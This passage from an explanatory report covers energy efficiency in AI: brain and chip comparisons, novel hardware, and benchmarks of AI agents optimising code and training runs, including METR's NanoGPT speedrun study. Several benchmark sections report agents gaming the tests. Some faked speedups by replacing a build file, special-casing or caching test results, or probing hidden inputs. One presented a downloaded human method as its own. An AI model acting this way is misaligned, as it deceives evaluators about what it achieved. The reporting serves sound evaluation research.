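In most real tasks nobody can specify Z, so the paper suggests measuring how much better a trained model compresses text. Its example compares two open Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model needs 2.98 bits per token on a test text, compared with 3.44 for the smaller one, which saves about 4.5×10⁸ bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4×10⁹ more joules, so it saved about 0.1 bits per additional joule.

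The choice of a billion tokens is arbitrary. Testing the same two models on a trillion tokens would give 100 bits per joule. The figure can therefore compare models tested the same way, but its distance from Landauer's ceiling has no physical meaning. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the figure depends on convention, and they offer their measures for relative comparisons, not as a universal score for intelligence.

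### Brains and machines

The human brain runs on about 20 W, which adds up to about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Like many writers, Takahashi and Hayashi contrast the 20 W figure with the megawatt-hours it takes to train a large AI model, and call biological intelligence orders of magnitude more efficient. This compares the brain's power with the total energy of a training run.

A better comparison is between the energy a brain uses while thinking and the energy a model uses while running. A person who thinks about a question for one minute uses about 1,200 joules in the brain, or 6,000 in the whole body at about 100 W. Google's wider estimate for a median Gemini prompt is 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. The brain and the model therefore use similar amounts of energy on short written questions, although nobody has checked that the answers are equally good. A person would still use far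 less energy on a task that takes them only a second but takes a model pages of reasoning.

Comparing operations per joule is less informative, because nobody knows how many operations the brain performs. Common estimates run from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ per second, at a lower precision than most scientific computing uses, and draws up to about 700 W. Depending on the estimate, the brain is from about a third as efficient as the chip to about 3,500 times as efficient.

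The larger dispute is over how much learning to include in the comparison. One view is that a training run corresponds to a person's childhood and education. A brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, or 1.3×10¹⁰ joules, nearly twice the 7.3×10⁹ that Takahashi and Hayashi estimate for training the larger Pythia model. With the chip efficiency they assume, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use 4×10¹³ joules, as much as about 3,200 brains use in 20 years. But a company can copy a model once it is trained, while each person has to learn from the beginning. If the model did the work of more than about 3,200 people, its training would take less energy per worker than a brain uses in those 20 years.

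Others argue that evolution was part of the brain's training, since babies are born with a great deal of useful structure. Counting the hundreds of millions of years over which nervous systems evolved would make the brain look extremely inefficient. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to contain what an adult knows, so it resembles a network's design more than its trained parameters. A comparison that counts evolution should also count the researchers' search for good designs. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so evolution contributed to their training too.

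Another argument is that the energy needed to produce one human expert includes the energy used by those who trained and didn't succeed. Thousands of children study the board game Go full-time for each one who becomes a world champion, and nobody can tell in advance who will succeed. If 10,000 of them study for ten years, their brains use about 6×10¹³ joules, more than the training run above. The champion's skill also fades with age, while a Go program keeps its strength and can be copied with almost no resources.

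Much of this energy went into things other than Go, because the children also learned to read, cook and make friends. The standard is also unfair, because only one person can be world champion, so thousands will fail however well they play. A fairer test would set a fixed playing strength and divide the energy of one education by the share of students who reach it, as in the formula for cost per success. It would count the machine's failed training runs in the same way.

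A comparison can also count the sunlight needed to produce the brain's food and the chip's electricity. Crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity, so feeding a brain takes much more sunlight per joule than powering a chip. Counting sunlight makes sense if land or sunlight is scarce, but not if the question is how well the brain itself uses energy.

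For many purposes, using far more energy than the brain would not matter much. A machine that used 10,000 times the brain's power would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is affordable for expert work in a data centre, but a robot's battery could not power such a machine.

### Hardware with a different design

In an ordinary chip, moving numbers can take much more energy than calculating with them. Ho and colleagues list about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit operation, compared with about 5 picojoules to fetch a single bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it in one operation. Designers have tried several ways to avoid this. In-memory chips do arithmetic where the numbers are stored. Analogue chips represent numbers as electrical quantities, so combining currents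 adds the numbers they represent. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely, and many use energy mainly when one artificial neuron sends a signal to another.

The most useful test runs the same network on both machines. In 2023, IBM researchers did this with NorthPole, a digital chip that keeps all its memory beside its arithmetic units. On ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images, they reported that NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule, a measure that accounts for both power and time, as a graphics chip made with a comparable manufacturing process. This comparison separates the effect of the design from that of improvements in manufacturing, but a buyer would want a comparison with the newest graphics chips. NorthPole's on-chip memory is also small, so a large language model has to be split across many chips.

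Another IBM team tested an analogue chip on speech recognition in the same year. On the chip, a small network that detects spoken keywords was as accurate as the software version, but a much larger one that transcribes speech was slightly less accurate. An ordinary computer did some calculations, so the chip's energy use covers only part of the task.

Ordinary chips also use less energy when they run a model at lower precision, though the model loses some accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues stored the parameters of a 14-billion-parameter model with 4 bits each instead of 16. Energy use fell 3.2-fold, while accuracy on a set of graduate-level questions fell from 54.5% to 49.0%. A new chip that saves energy at lower precision therefore needs to be compared with an ordinary chip at the same precision. Otherwise, some of the savings from lower precision will be attributed to the new chip's design.

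The evidence from neuromorphic chips is weaker for language models. In 2025, researchers ran a specially designed model with 370 million parameters on Intel's Loihi 2. They reported up to three times the speed and half the energy of transformer models on a small graphics chip, and called the results preliminary. The two chips ran different models, so the saving may come partly from the model's design. Models of this size are also far less capable than those in commercial use.

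Cultured neurons have only managed much easier tasks. In 2022, researchers at the company Cortical Labs and several universities connected about 800,000 brain cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The cells returned the ball more often after a few minutes of feedback. Later work found that such cultures improved with less practice than some standard learning programs, but this does not mean they used less energy. An energy comparison would need a program that plays equally well, and it would have to count the incubator, nutrients and electronics that keep the cells alive and read their signals. Simplified Pong takes so little computation that an ordinary program could play it well on a very small chip.

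## How are AI systems tested on making programs cheaper to run?

Rewriting a program so that the same chip has less work to do also saves energy and money. To test whether AI agents can do this, researchers give them correct but slow programs, let them edit the code, and measure how much faster the new versions run.

### A test from start to finish

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 12 tests of this kind, built from open-source C code, including a database query engine and a climate model. The median test has about 15,000 lines of code. An AI model added inefficiencies to the code, such as data arranged so that the processor often waits for memory.

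The agent receives the source code and a description of the problem. It can measure where the program spends its time, edit the code, compile it and run a visible test. It can't see the hidden tests or the fast version the researchers keep for reference.

When the agent stops, a separate evaluator compiles the old and new versions and runs the hidden tests. If the new version gives wrong answers, its speed doesn't count. Otherwise the evaluator times both versions repeatedly on the same computer and calculates

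speedup = old running time ÷ new running time

A program that took 12 seconds and now takes 3 has a speedup of 4. Software then screens the results for signs of cheating, and an expert reads the code and the record of the agent's work in suspicious cases.

### Shortcuts

The audit was necessary. In the first round, one agent's speedup was measured at 493 times, while the highest that Cui and colleagues verified in the whole study was 23.5 times. An agent running GPT-5.5 made the climate model appear 110 times faster by replacing a file that the build process should have produced, and the researchers discarded the result.

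Other agents studied how the test used the program and wrote code that produced the expected answers without doing the operations being tested. Suppose a test stores a million values in a dictionary and looks them up. If each value is the key plus one, a program can return the key plus one without storing anything. Cui and colleagues wrote stricter instructions that forbid tricks like this and repeated the affected tests. The six results they kept had speedups of 1.0 to 13.1 times.

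Specialising a program can be legitimate. A company that runs the same calculation on the same kind of data every night benefits from code that suits only that data. Cui and colleagues treat specialisation as cheating if the speedup would disappear when the test data were replaced with equivalent data.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) tests how much AI agents can speed up 722 kernels, short calculations that take up much of the running time in scientific programs and neural networks. The agent can check its current speedup with a scoring tool, but the final grade uses new inputs from a secret source. When the researchers kept the inputs fixed instead, one answer achieved a measured speedup of 5,309 times by storing its earlier result and returning it again. On new inputs, its speedup was 20 times.

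Another agent tried to discover the size of the hidden inputs. The scoring tool returns only a speedup, so the agent submitted code that paused for a time based on the input size, planning to calculate the size from the speedup. This did not help, because the final test used different inputs.

Fresh inputs also catch errors that a narrower test would miss. In one search problem, the agents could read a program that generated test inputs and always placed the match in the same region. Twelve answers searched that region first, so they were correct on every input from that generator but wrong whenever there was an earlier match, as there was in the hidden tests.

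### Is the new version really faster?

A program rarely takes exactly the same time twice, because other processes interrupt it and the processor's fast memory holds different data. Early benchmarks did little to account for this variation. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four of them, two of which had timed each program only once. Each of the 1,538 tasks came with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. Over 30 runs of each solution, only 94 of the supposedly faster ones (6.11%) were significantly faster.

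Le and colleagues then read 308 of the failures. In 99, the supposedly faster code contained no meaningful improvement. The other 209 contained changes that should have helped, but the test inputs were too small or too easy to show a difference. For example, a ten-item list is too short to show the advantage of merge sort.

Later test suites took their tasks from real software projects and compared the AI's work with an expert's improvement. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, re-ran the experts' changes on four types of cloud computer. In a suite called SWE-Perf, only 11 of the 140 changes still met the suite's criteria every time, and the median change in running time was 0.03%, far too small to measure reliably. In SWE-fficiency, which uses more demanding workloads, 411 of 498 changes met that suite's criteria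 every time.

Noise can also make a program look faster when an agent tries many edits and keeps the fastest. Suppose timings have a standard deviation of 3% and the agent tries 20 edits that don't affect speed. The fastest of the 20 timings is typically about 1.9 standard deviations better than average, so the winning edit will look nearly 6% faster. Timing the final program again removes this false gain.

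In *HPCAgent-Bench*, the judge runs each program once to warm up and then times it repeatedly on several inputs. It compares the median times and applies a rank test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such a difference. If the difference fails the test, the judge records a speedup of 1, meaning no change in speed.

Results vary much more between runs of the same agent than between timings of the same program. Budanaz and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3.8-27B, 20 times on the same kernel. Its programs used four different algorithms, and their speedups ranged from 0.51 (a slowdown) to 100. The researchers estimate that a comparison with one run on each of 40 kernels can't detect speed differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2 times.

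A genuine speedup may still depend on the computer running the program. When Budanaz and colleagues tested their agents' solutions on a machine from another manufacturer, they had to leave out 29% of the C programs because these used instructions specific to the first machine. Of the remaining C programs, 99% still gave correct answers, and their speedups ranked in nearly the same order as on the first machine.

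### Averaging speedups

Suppose ten programs each take 10 seconds. An agent makes nine of them 1.1 times faster and the tenth 500 times faster. The arithmetic mean of the speedups is 51, but the total running time only falls from 100 seconds to about 82, a speedup of 1.22 times.

The arithmetic mean of speedups can also produce contradictory results. If program A is twice as fast as B on one task and half as fast on another, its speedups over B are 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25. But B's speedups over A are 0.5 and 2, so each program appears to be 25% faster than the other.

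The geometric mean avoids the contradiction. For n speedups it is

(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of speedups of 2 and 0.5 is 1, as it should be. For the ten programs, it is 2.0. Extreme values still have some influence. If the speedup of 500 became 5,000, the geometric mean would rise to 2.6, while the arithmetic mean would rise to 501.

Leaving out failed tasks can distort any average. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, the model GLM-5.1 had the highest geometric mean, 9.9, without coming first on any task. It had no valid result on two tasks where no other agent got beyond 2.3, so its average covered mostly tasks with room for large gains. GPT-5.5 had a mean of 9.2 in the same harness, but on the nine tasks that both models completed, its mean was 13.7 and GLM-5.1's was 9.8.

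A few bad results can outweigh all the others in an agent's SWE-fficiency score. For each task, the benchmark divides the agent's speedup by the expert's. It then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the ratios' inverses. A ratio of 1 adds 1 to that sum, but the lowest ratio allowed, 0.001, adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the lowest ratio on one would score 0.33 instead of 1. Chen and colleagues found that the worst ten of the 498 tasks carried 58.5–82.8% of the weight in real scores. Limiting the penalty for a single task changed the rankings of six of the eight agents they compared.

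### Speeding up whole applications

Speeding up one part of a program can save at most the time that part takes. If a calculation takes 20% of the running time, reducing its time to zero makes the program only 1.25 times faster. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore times complete scientific applications. Most of its 32 tasks come from supercomputing competitions. In one task, the program simulates air flowing past a wing, and the hidden tests change the airspeed and the wing's angle.

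Each agent has eight hours per task. Its score is the share of the original running time that it saves:

score = 1 − (new time ÷ old time)

Wrong programs and slower programs score zero. A speedup of 2 scores 0.5, a speedup of 10 scores 0.9 and a speedup of 100 scores 0.99, so no single result can dominate the average.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 agents on 32 tasks each, for a total of 512 outcomes. The agents produced a correct program in 472 cases, and 346 of those programs were at least 1.25 times faster than the original. The table shows how many tasks reached each level of speedup for four of the agents.

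| Model | At least 1.25 times | At least 2 times | At least 10 times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 23 | 4 | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 22 | 5 | 59.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 13 | 4 | 42.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 24 | 8 | 1 | 37.9% |

GPT-6.1 Terra wrote a correct program for each of the 32 tasks but scored lower than Kimi K3, which did so for 28. Terra produced more small speedups than Kimi K3 but fewer large ones. Their order might change in another trial, since two other agents' scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points across repeated runs. Claude Opus 5.5's score includes three zeros for runs that its provider's safety system stopped.

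A large speedup may also mean that the original program was badly set up. To check, Liu and colleagues tried standard build and runtime settings without changing the code. Only one program, the molecular simulator GROMACS, became more than 1.25 times faster, running 2.23 times as fast as before. GPT-6 Astra's three attempts at GROMACS reached speedups of 2.18 to 2.21, no better than changing the settings alone. On a task that solves a large system of equations, the settings made no difference, while Astra's programs were 29 to 37 times faster. When speedups were measured against programs with the better settings, the agents' scores fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 points.

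That check rules out poor settings but not a poor choice of method in the original code. The final program in Leiserson's matrix lecture was 53,292 times faster than the Python version, but only about 3,000 times faster than the first version in C. Both figures are correct, but neither is a comparison with the best program already available.

It can also be hard to credit a speedup to any one edit. In a program that simulates quantum circuits, one agent delayed loading some software libraries until the program needed them. By itself, this change made the program 1.01 times as fast. After another edit let the program avoid those libraries altogether, the same change made it about 6.4 times as fast.

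### Making AI itself cheaper to run

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the software that trains and runs AI models. Its 25 tasks range from single operations on a graphics chip to complete systems. Six models each attempted every task once, with 12 or 24 hours per attempt, and the experiments used over 10,000 hours of graphics-chip time.

GPT-6 Astra led after a quarter of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point and finished first on 17 tasks. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best result during the second half. The median of these gains was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%.

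Hu and colleagues also compared one long run with the best of four short runs that used the same total chip time. Across two models and six tasks, the best short runs matched the long runs on single operations but scored only 77% as high on complete systems. Complete systems may need a series of changes that build on one another, which a short run has no time to finish.

Claude Opus 5.5 improved a human-designed method for compressing the working memory of a video-generating model. Its version made the memory 19.9 times smaller, compared with 6.8 times for the original, and gave better picture quality. Both methods group similar data and store the differences from each group. Claude's version first rearranges those differences so that a few numbers hold most of the information, then gives common values shorter codes. The agent achieved this by combining well-known techniques. A smaller memory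 allows the model to run on a cheaper machine, although compressing and decompressing the data also takes computation.

For an early submission on the same task, Claude downloaded the human method's parameters from the internet and presented them as its own. A separate AI model that checked every submission against the rules rejected it.

### Tuning or a new algorithm?

An agent can make a program faster by tuning the existing code, by switching to a better algorithm that programmers already know, or by inventing a new one. Switching from pairwise sorting to merge sort, which is well known, might make a program 25,000 times faster, while a new algorithm might reduce the running time by only 2%. Measuring the speedup is therefore not enough to determine which of the three the agent did.

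It is also hard to tell from a benchmark whether a model devised an improvement or reproduced one from its training data. SWE-Perf, SWE-fficiency and similar suites use improvements that programmers have already published, which may be in that data. *Accelerate Bench* does not tie its tasks to a known improvement, but its applications are famous and much advice about speeding them up is public. The best evidence that a model devised an improvement is a result better than any in the literature, and confirming this requires a thorough literature search.

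The best-known attempt to find such results is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop that imitates natural selection.

A language model takes some of the better programs found so far and proposes changes to them. The evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best ones become the starting points for the next round.

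Keeping only the best program could leave the search stuck, because a promising new approach often scores badly at first. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve maintains variety through techniques such as keeping separate populations and considering features like a program's length as well as its score.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications of single numbers, and it works for complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a four-by-four matrix as a two-by-two arrangement of smaller matrices and using his method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49.

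The saving grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to a large matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows allows six rounds (4⁶ = 4,096). Strassen's method takes 49⁶ multiplications and AlphaEvolve's takes 48⁶, about 12% fewer. In practice, extra additions and memory traffic can cancel this gain, so the result is more a mathematical advance than a faster program.

Anyone can check the method by multiplying out its formulas, and other researchers soon confirmed and extended it. In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic produced a version that uses only rational numbers. Others pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and that Abraham Waksman had reduced this to 46 in 1970. Those methods work only if xy equals yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices in general, so a program can't apply them repeatedly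 to blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's result is therefore new only among methods that work on blocks. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had already found a block method with 47 multiplications, but that method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaEvolve has also tuned software and hardware. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists data-centre scheduling, matrix kernels, circuit design and compiler output among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google reported that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. It also reported that a kernel used to train its Gemini models became 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means a speedup of 1.23, the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time.

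These savings are plausible, but they depend on Google's private software and workloads, so outsiders can't check them as they checked the matrix method. Outsiders have had more success reproducing AlphaEvolve's published results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matched or beat them on five of nine benchmark problems. The comparison used AlphaEvolve's reported scores rather than running both systems on the same budget, so it doesn't show which one needs fewer resources for its search. Developers of later systems also have the advantage of knowing what score is possible.

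### When does a saving repay the search?

A speedup score usually leaves out what the agent spent to find it. Let K be the cost of the search, c the cost of running the old program once and s the speedup. Each run of the new program saves c(1 − 1/s), so the number of runs needed to repay the search is

n = K ÷ [c(1 − 1/s)]

Suppose a search costs $20 and the old program costs one cent per run.

| Speedup | Saving per run | Runs needed to repay $20 |
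|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.2 cents | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 cents | 4,000 |
| 10 | 0.9 cents | about 2,220 |
| 100 | 0.99 cents | about 2,020 |

A small speedup may never recover the cost of producing it if people seldom run the program. Improving a speedup from 10 times to 100 times hardly matters, because the new program can't save more than the old one cost to run. Even an infinite speedup would need 2,000 runs to recover the cost of producing it.

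The savings also have to cover failed searches. If two in three searches produce a useful speedup, the searches cost $30 per success, and the break-even point for a speedup of 2 rises from 4,000 runs to 6,000.

K is hard to measure because the cost depends on how a tester counts repeated text. In an earlier version of *Accelerate Bench*, the model Hy4-Preview processed an average of 49 million tokens per task, including text that it had to read again at each step. Providers usually charge much less for this repeated text. When Budanaz and colleagues counted each piece of text once, two harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B cost about the same, but when they charged every repetition in full, one harness was 2.34 times cheaper than the other.

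Spending less on the search can also make the result worse. When Budanaz and colleagues removed the scoring tool, the agents' token costs fell by a factor of about 1.7, but their speedups were 12% smaller. The cheaper search could be the better choice for a program that will run a few thousand times, but over a billion runs the lost speedup could outweigh the savings.

Human work may cost more than the tokens. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months refining their experiments, often after discovering that they had not specified the problem properly. If that work cost $60,000, a speedup of 2 would repay it after 12 million runs of the program in the table. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing and saves 0.7% of it would recover that amount in just over three days.

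## Do AI agents beat human experts at making training cheaper?

An AI agent can try to speed up the program that trains a model. Whether it does this better than human experts depends on how much each may spend and how efficient the program already is. A fair test therefore needs a training program that experts have worked on for a long time and an estimate of what their work cost.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

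The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). Training ends when the loss falls to 3.28 on web text that the model has not trained on. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27). Every entry runs on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, so contestants can gain only from better algorithms and software.

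Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records, which cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR classified the records by where the main idea came from. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted from earlier work made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, imports account for over half of the gain and inventions for about a seventh.

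The share of inventions grew once contestants had caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That one was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the parameters, which cut training time by 21%. Other developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

The official history credits four of the 77 records to AI systems, each with a human co-contributor. *Aster* (2026) describes one that cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by using memory better and avoiding repeated calculations. It reports gains of 0.9% and 1.3% from two earlier AI systems, Locus and Hiverge. The fourth system, Station, found that one setting had had no effect on the compiled program for months. METR considers all four contributions fairly shallow, but no more so than many recent human ones. Because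 METR doesn't know how many attempts failed, what they cost or how much people guided them, the records can't show whether the agents were cheaper than people.

### Fewer operations or better use of the chips?

Hans Gundlach, who led the MIT study of the origins of algorithmic progress, used AI models to estimate how many operations each record needed. That number fell almost as fast as the training time. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, made training only about 1.1 times faster. The first program already used well-optimised software, which left little room for such gains.

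A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. That greatly overstates the pace of research, because the first program used a recipe close to GPT-2's and contestants began by adding techniques that others had developed since 2019. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6-fold a year.

This is close to the 1.58-fold a year that he derives from the MIT study for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The agreement may be partly luck. The MIT experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold for 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun's rate gives 6.8-fold. Gundlach suspects that some of the speedrun's tricks work only on small models or only on this benchmark, and that the MIT study missed some real innovations. The speedrun also keeps the training text and the model's size fixed, so it can't measure gains from better data or gains that grow with scale.

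### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to illustrate a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human experts achieve the same improvement.

Let A(x) be the agent's improvement, in percent, after it has spent x dollars, and let c be what people charge for a 1% improvement. Over a short stretch of progress, people who spend x dollars improve the program by x/c percent. The horizon is the budget x* at which

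A(x*) = x* ÷ c

Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then nothing more, while people charge $2,500 for each 1%. The horizon is $2,500, where both reach 1%. With a budget of $1,000, the agent is ahead by 1% to 0.4%, but with $5,000, people are ahead by 2% to 1%.

At the horizon, using the agent saves nothing. The best plan in this example is to stop the agent at $500 and pay people for any further progress. This saves $2,000, which METR calls the cost saving. The cost saving is closer to the agent's economic value, but METR finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate. If people never caught up with the agent, there would be no horizon, and a tester could instead compare the cost of another 1% improvement from each.

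### What people charge for 1%

METR asked two of the most active contestants how long they had worked on six of their records. They reported 142 hours for a total improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Individual records ranged from 4 to 53 hours per 1%.

METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the related discussion. Its estimates for the six records were too low by more than a third, so METR multiplied every estimate by 1.58. The corrected figures give about 16 hours per 1% since January 2025. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

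The true cost could easily be higher. One contestant spent about 500 further hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contestants reported. METR left out this time and the work of researchers whose papers the contestants used. It also left out computing costs, but each contestant spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing across all their records.

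### What the agents achieved with $10,000

METR gave six models the speedrun's 78th record, a program from March 2026 that trains in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips for its experiments and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the chips. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' spending.

METR had seen agents try to cheat in earlier versions of the test, so it kept the timer and the loss calculation in files the agents could not edit. The program also checked that the model was untrained when the timer started.

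METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times to remove false gains from noisy timings. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

METR estimates that people would have achieved an improvement of about 4% for $10,000. Opus 4.8's improvement was equivalent to about 24 hours of human work, out of the roughly 1,650 hours that people had put into the speedrun.

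Prior knowledge probably did not inflate these results, since none of the models showed any knowledge of the records that followed the 78th. In a separate test that started from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 did apply later records from memory, and METR discarded those runs. The 78th record already contained some improvements found by AI systems, which may have left less for METR's agents to find.

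### If human work is cheaper or more expensive

METR also calculated the horizons with two other values for the human cost of a 1% improvement.

| Human cost of 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work costs four times as much, the horizons grow by about the same factor. If it costs 2.5 times less, they shrink by factors of 27 and 14, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Opus 4.8. The agents found their main improvements only after spending a lot of money, and at $1,000 per 1%, people had already overtaken them by then. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit for a run, so it seems to rely on extrapolating the agent's curve.

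METR thinks its harness made the agents run too many experiments, but that cheaper runs would barely change the horizons. The table supports this if human work costs $2,500 per 1%. If Opus 4.8's work cost a quarter as much, its horizon would rise only from $3,300 to $3,600, a quarter of the $14,400 in the last row. But if human work costs $1,000 per 1%, making the agent 2.5 times cheaper would raise its horizon from $120 to $1,320. METR's conclusion therefore depends on human work being as expensive as it estimates.

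### Which changes were worth keeping?

METR asked the person who maintains the speedrun whether the two best agents' changes were good enough to accept. The table lists the largest changes. The gains are estimates from the agents' own runs, so they add up to more than the confirmed totals.

| Model | Change | Gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Fewer training steps, with a larger share in the final stage | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
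| Opus 4.8 | Fewer earlier tokens for some layers to consult in the final stage | about 0.6% | Acceptable but less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the planned end until the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's recent parameters for the final check | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | No more updates to some large layers once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |
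| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of the training text | 0.4% | Good |

The two brittle changes help a program reach the 3.28 target, but they would be of little use to someone who wants a better model. The maintainer thought the underlying techniques were reasonable but that the agents had fitted them too closely to the target.

The maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas, but those ideas account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. If the same shares apply throughout the runs, counting only acceptable changes lowers the horizons to at most about $2,000 for Opus 4.8 and $1,150 for GPT-5.5.

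Most of the agents' work was tuning. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by trying different combinations of a few settings. The maintainer called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they were less useful for training other models. One exception was a faster way to load text, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring how long each part of a training step took, much as a human engineer would.

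### Why agents start fast and fall behind

Even if an agent does more than a person for the first $1,000, running it ten times might not be better than paying a person $10,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), who both work at METR, explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while the agent picks faster but can reach only the lower branches.

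Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. People and agents find apples at rates r_H and r_A, and x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on each. The share of apples left is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose the agent can reach 20% of the apples. For each $1,000, r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.05.

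| Spending | Agent alone has picked | People alone have picked |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| $4,400 | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| $10,000 | 20.0% | 39.3% |

The expenditure horizon is $4,400. A second $1,000 of agent work adds only 4.7 points, because the agent searches the same branches again. The cheapest plan here is to spend about $1,560 on the agent and the rest on people, because beyond that point another dollar picks more apples if it is spent on people.

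Human work leaves fewer improvements to find, but it removes easy and hard ones in the same proportion, so it slows people and agents equally. Earlier agent work removes only the easy ones, which shortens the horizon of later agents unless they can find harder ones.

METR's results fit this model only roughly. The agents' progress slowed, as the model predicts, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still improving after spending thousands of dollars, gaining a similar amount each time their spending doubled. Progress like this has no fixed ceiling, although steady human progress would still overtake it. The model also leaves out people who work with agents and the possibility that a human discovery creates new work for agents. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that agents could do a week to a month of professional work on a well-optimised problem. METR later measured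 about three working days on the speedrun, which is below that range.

### A 52-fold gain and a 1.5% gain

An earlier METR test, RE-Bench, showed the same crossover in 2024. It had seven research-engineering tasks for agents and human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the agents. RE-Bench's curves of score against cost left out the cost of computing for experiments, which was the largest cost in the speedrun test.

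Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a result that seems to contradict METR's. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

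The two results are compatible because the starting programs are very different. By METR's figures, the first $50,000 of human work made the speedrun about 14 times faster, and the next $200,000 made it only about another 2.3 times faster. An agent that turned the original 2024 program into the 78th record would score over 30, even if it used only techniques that other people had published. An agent that improved the 78th record by 1.5% would score 1.015, although that may be harder. Anthropic warns that its multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not represent a real-world training speedup.

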